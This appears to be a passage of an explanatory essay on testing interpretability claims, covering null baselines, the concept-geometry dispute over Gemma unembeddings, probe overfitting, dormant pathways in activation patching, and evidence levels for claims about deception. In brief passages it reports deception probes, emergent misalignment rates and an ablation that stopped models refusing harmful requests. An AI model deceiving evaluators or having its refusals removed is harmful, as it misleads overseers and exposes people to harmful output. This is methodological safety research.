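Passing the shuffle test shows only that some columns are correlated. A pattern that reflects whether the word "Banana" was added to a text would pass as easily as one that reflects whether the text is true. A random walk also passes. With 1,000 positions in 10,000 dimensions, its PC1 explains 61 per cent of the variance, while PC1 of the shuffled table explains well under 1 per cent. Shuffling destroys the order of the steps as well as the correlations, so sequential data need to be compared with simulated random walks instead.

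Shuffled columns are also a poor null for t-SNE and UMAP, because shuffling spreads the variance over more dimensions, which makes the distances more uniform. A sample from a single Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, plotted with the same settings, is a better null. If its plot shows clusters, the settings are producing them.

A randomly initialised network is a null for a different claim, that training gave the model some representation. Méloux and colleagues turn this into a significance test. They apply the same analysis to the trained network and to B random ones, and compute

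p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or 0.08. Twenty random networks are enough to reach p < 0.05, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21.

The test was tried on three kinds of probe. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the 100 random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The third kind predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the small model Pythia-160M, and the random networks for this test kept the trained token embeddings, with everything after them randomised. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly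 better than the random layers.

The test measures what training added to the network, so these results don't mean that BERT has no information about sentiment. Even a random network passes on much of the information in the words, and "terrible" is a strong clue by itself.

Méloux and colleagues list other nulls, including shuffled labels, partly trained models and random rotations of the activations. Rotations suit claims about individual neurons, but they can't check a plot. They leave every distance unchanged, so PCA, t-SNE and UMAP would draw essentially the same picture.

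### Triangles and tetrahedra made of words

A dispute over the geometry of concepts shows how much the choice of null matters. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied unembeddings, the fixed vectors that a model compares with its final activation to choose the next token. In Gemma-2B, each token's unembedding has 2,048 numbers. They first whitened these vectors by centring and rescaling them so that the variance is equal in every direction. They then computed a vector for each concept. Along the vector for "animal", for example, all the animal words have about the same position, well away from other words.

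"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" predicted that the vector for "bird" would equal the vector for "animal" plus a step at right angles to it, because making an animal word more likely should not change the odds between birds and mammals. It also predicted that a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, would form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three alternatives and a tetrahedron for four. Plots of animal words seemed to confirm both predictions, and the paper won first prize at a 2024 workshop.

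*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the plots with five meaningless categories of roughly 100 words each. One began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The new plots looked much the same as the originals. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues expanded the critique in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They found the same geometry in untrained, whitened unembeddings and called the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

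This objection is hard to answer for the simplex, because any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle and any four that don't lie in a plane form a tetrahedron. In 2,048 dimensions, almost any four vectors qualify. Park replied that the theory also predicts that the words in each category gather at its corner, which they do with some scatter. Nonsense categories need not satisfy this stronger claim. The size of a simplex is also informative, though its shape is not. A reader who repeated the plots with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, but their corners lay closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

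The right angle between "animal" and the step from "animal" to "bird" is harder to explain. The critics attributed it to random vectors being nearly perpendicular in many dimensions, but that isn't enough. If two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the step from the first to the second makes an angle of 135 degrees with the first, a cosine of −0.71. Similarly, when Park and colleagues replaced "animal" with a randomly chosen concept, the cosine was far from 0.

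The missing ingredient is that every bird word is also an animal word. Suppose the words have random, mutually perpendicular vectors of squared length L, and a concept's vector is the average of its words. If there are n animal words, and some of them are birds, then

animal · animal = L/n
bird · animal = L/n

The difference is zero, so the step from "animal" to "bird" is exactly perpendicular to "animal", whatever the words mean.

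Park conceded that the first version lacked baselines, and the second version includes this one. Park and colleagues shuffled the unembeddings among the words, which made "bird" and "animal" nested lists of unrelated vectors. The cosine stayed near 0. They then estimated each concept from its own random 70 per cent of the words, so that the lists were no longer nested. The cosine was still near 0 with the real unembeddings but fell to around −0.2 with the shuffled ones. The calculation with averages gives similar values: −0.24 if the broader category has twice as many words as the narrower one, and −0.16 if it has four times as many.

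The real words pass this test because animal words share a large component that remains when the lists change. Another of the new tests shows such sharing more directly, using 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Park and colleagues fitted a vector to 70 per cent of each category's words and projected the other 30 per cent onto it, on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. With shuffled unembeddings, the held-out words also scored near 0.

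One intervention result still lacks a shuffled control. When Park and colleagues added the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the model's final activation, the log-odds of animal words over plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while those of reptiles over mammals hardly changed (−0.06). But they tested the intervention on the same words that defined the direction. Two lists of 100 random vectors, with each list's average as its concept vector, would give a similar result: a change of about 6.4 between the lists and none on average within a list.

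The critics had also plotted "joy" and "sadness" as perpendicular, although opposites might be expected to point in opposite directions. Park answered that their plot didn't use a vector for joy. When both vectors were computed, their cosine was 0.22. Park also argued that some contexts make both words more likely, so the vectors need not be opposed. The critics remained worried about what this means for steering.

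### Where the hierarchy comes from

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, asked what produces the pattern. They started from the fact that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. In their fit to a small hierarchy of organisms, a measure of co-occurrence fell by about 71 per cent with each extra step between two words in the hierarchy.

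Nava and Wyart proved that word vectors built from such co-occurrence statistics have principal components that divide the hierarchy from coarse to fine. The first component doesn't distinguish the branches, the second separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Because the components for splits at the same level have equal variance, Nava and Wyart compared whole groups of components instead of single ones. On thousands of small hierarchies, Gemma 2B's unembeddings matched the prediction much better with the correct labels than with shuffled ones. The co-occurrence vectors also reproduced the nearly right angles between a concept and its refinements.

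The hierarchical pattern is therefore real, in the sense that shuffled data lack it. But it is weak evidence for Park and colleagues' explanation that right angles let a model adjust one concept without disturbing another. Nava and Wyart go further, saying that the organisation "is not driven by" its function. Their result shows only that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern, so function could still contribute. Their theory also covers simple word vectors, not the training of a transformer, and they left out words with more than one meaning.

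### Held-out data

Many plots use a trained probe's direction as an axis. With few points and many dimensions, such a plot separates the probe's training points even if the labels are meaningless.

Take 200 random points in 4,096 dimensions and label each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. A direction w that puts every point exactly at its label has to satisfy

w · xᵢ = yᵢ for i = 1, …, 200

Finding a vector w that projects 200 random points in 4,096 dimensions exactly onto their labels, +1 or −1, means solving 200 equations in 4,096 unknowns. Random points are linearly independent, so a solution exists for every possible set of labels. Plotted along w, the points fall exactly at +1 and −1, and the AUROC is 1. If every coordinate has a variance of 1 and w is the shortest solution, new points from the same source land around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.23, whatever their labels, and the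 AUROC is 0.5.

In a 4,096-dimensional space, a linear boundary with an offset can separate up to 4,097 points by label even when the labels are random. With 8,194 points, such a boundary exists for half of all possible labellings, and with 9,000 it exists for almost none. Even a simpler direction can separate random groups. With 100 random points in each group, projecting them onto the line between the two group averages puts the groups about nine standard deviations apart.

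To check whether a direction fitted using labels really separates two classes, researchers can fit it on some of the data and plot the rest. Reducing the activations to a small number of components first also helps, provided the labels aren't used to choose the components. In 50 dimensions, for example, a linear boundary has almost no chance of perfectly separating 200 points with random labels.

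The choice of held-out data determines what the test can detect. If tokens from one conversation appear in both the training and held-out data, a probe can succeed by recognising the conversation. Holding out whole conversations prevents this, and holding out whole topics or templates is stricter. But no split can reveal a confound that runs through the entire dataset. If every deceptive example follows an instruction to lie, the held-out deceptive examples do too. This is why the sarcasm and recital tests of deception probes needed new data.

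The method needs adapting for t-SNE because the standard algorithm cannot add new points to an existing map. A researcher can instead plot a second sample separately or test the grouping with a probe in the full space. UMAP can add new points, but it tends to fit even random ones into the map's existing shape.

### Measurements in the full space, and repeated runs

A researcher who sees two clusters in a plot can compute a measure of their separation, such as the silhouette score, on the original activations and compare it with the score after shuffling the labels. This works only if the labels come from something other than the plot.

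Cutting a single bell-shaped cloud of points in half through the middle produces two groups whose averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart along the axis that was split. With 100 points in each half, an ordinary significance test gives a t value of about 19, even though the cloud has no clusters and the difference comes only from the cut. Méloux and colleagues note that circular analyses of this kind in brain imaging produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour. A safer procedure is to find the groups in one set of texts, write down what distinguishes them, and check whether the same distinction holds in another set.

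What a repeated run tests depends on what changes between runs. A new random seed for t-SNE tests only whether the optimiser produces the pattern consistently. A new sample of texts tests whether the pattern depends on a few examples, and a newly trained network tests whether it is specific to one model. Changing the perplexity, the layer or the wording of the prompt shows how far the result depends on the researcher's choices.

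A plotted pattern can also depend on how the points are labelled. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same model responses with different configurations of an automatic judge, and the share labelled misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. In a plot coloured by such labels, changes in the judge's configuration would change the colours even if no point moved.

A pattern can appear in every run and still be misleading. Méloux and colleagues distinguish estimation errors, which vary from run to run, from cases where several incompatible explanations fit equally well or where the measured quantity isn't the one the claim is about. Repetition reveals only estimation errors. For example, PCA turns every high-dimensional random walk into nearly the same arch, so a hundred reruns would agree even if the data were only a random walk.

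### Interventions and dormant pathways

Besides steering, researchers can use activation patching to test whether a model uses a direction. This method copies part of an activation from one input into the model's processing of another. To test a single direction, researchers replace only the activation's position along that direction.

Even a successful patch can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described the problem in 2023, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, and a model with three numbers in its activation is enough to show it. For an input x, let

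activation = (x, 0, x)
output = 2 × (second number) + (third number)

The output is always x. The model computes it from the third number and never uses the first. The second number is dormant, meaning it is always 0 in ordinary use but would affect the output if it changed.

Inputs of 1 and −1 fall on opposite sides along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, so a plot or a probe separates them perfectly, including on new data. When the model runs on x = 1, its activation is (1, 0, 1). Patching in the position along this direction from x = −1 changes the activation to (0, −1, 1) and the output to −1, the same output as for x = −1. The patch has this effect even though the direction contains nothing that the model normally uses, because it moves part of the difference recorded in the unused number into the dormant one.

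Patching each number separately exposes this. Replacing only the first number has no effect because the model ignores it, and replacing only the second has no effect because it is 0 for both inputs. Replacing only the third changes the output to −1, as it should. Another warning sign is that the original patch sets the second number to −1, a value no real input produces.

An intervention that doesn't change a model's output can mislead too. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a model that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either contains a 1. Deleting just one of them has no effect because the other is sufficient, so someone who ran only those tests would conclude that neither matters. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that A does have an effect.

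Gupta and colleagues point out that the best direction for predicting a behaviour may differ from the best one for controlling it. Failed steering is therefore no reason to discard a direction as a detector, but it weakens any claim that the direction causes the behaviour. They cite a study of refusals by Arditi and colleagues (2024) as an example of how to support stronger claims. That study removed one direction from several models' activations, which stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and left their scores on general tests almost unchanged. A random direction of the same length is a useful further control, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model.

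### Features of the activations and features of the model

In early 2025, two interpretability researchers argued that methods such as PCA tend to find whatever best describes the statistical pattern of the activations, instead of the quantities that the model uses in its later computations. They called the first "features of the activations" and the second "features of the model."

One example is a model that receives two numbers, x and y, and processes them independently. The pairs in the data all happen to lie on a complicated curve. The curve appears in a plot of the activations and again in held-out data, and shuffling the columns removes it. It passes all of these tests even though it comes from the data and the model doesn't use it.

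In another example, ten neurons together compute x², and the next layer uses one weighted sum of them. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space then affects the output, and PCA may not find it. A commenter who tried this confirmed that PCA gave other directions, but recovered the right one from the gradient of the output, which measures how much the output changes with a small change in each neuron. This gradient points along exactly the direction the next layer uses. The two researchers also recommend using information from later layers or from the weights.

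Some readers thought the argument was too pessimistic. One replied that a layer's activations contain everything the model needs for its prediction, so they are a good place to start. Another said that finding a single "red square" feature is useful even if the model handles "red" and "square" separately, because it shows which concepts the model represents. The researchers answered that the same defence would apply to the raw neurons, which describe the activations perfectly but which nobody finds easy to interpret, and that the whole task is to work out which combinations the model uses.

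Others suggested that steering along a direction or deleting it is enough to show whether the model uses it. One of the researchers objected that a direction merely close to the right one would also have an effect, but accepted that this doesn't prove the approach hopeless.

Whether a plotted feature must be one the model uses depends on the purpose of the research. A deception detector can work with a feature the model never uses, as long as that feature keeps accompanying deception. However, the association may come from the texts and disappear when they change. Altering or explaining the model's behaviour requires a feature the model uses.

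### Which tests a claim needs

Gupta and colleagues propose three levels of evidence for claims about misaligned behaviour. Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate in a defined setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has consistent effects that matter for safety, across different prompts and users. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, which requires interventions and tests of other explanations. A study need not reach these levels in order, since it can establish a narrow cause without showing any wider harm.

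They wrote this scheme for behaviour, and a plot of activations contains none. But the principle that each claim needs its own kind of support carries over:

| Claim based on a plot | Tests it needs |
|---|---|
| These two sets of texts have different activations | Measurement in the full space, null data, held-out texts |
| The difference reflects deception, not wording or role-play | Matched examples that have the confound without the deception, and new datasets |
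| Training produced this representation | Comparison with randomly initialised networks |
| A detector based on the difference would help users | Realistic conversations, varied prompts, and a count of false alarms |
| The model uses this direction when it deceives | Interventions, random directions as controls, and a check for dormant pathways |

A claim that a model intends to deceive also needs a measurable definition of intention. Gupta and colleagues suggest defining deception by its observable results, such as outputs that systematically make an evaluator less accurate.

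Behavioural rates also need a null comparison. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers to unrelated questions counted as misaligned. A similar rate after training on harmful examples therefore does not show that the harm in those examples caused the misalignment.

One objection is that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation long after the harm was apparent. Gupta and colleagues agree that weak evidence can justify action, and would accept behavioural evidence alone as a reason for monitoring, follow-up studies or public disclosure. They want functional evidence to strengthen the case for restricting a model's deployment, and causal evidence for a safety argument that has to hold in new conditions. On that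 view, a developer who sees honest and deceptive activations separate in a PCA plot could immediately start monitoring the direction that separates them, but tell regulators only that two sets of test prompts gave different activations.
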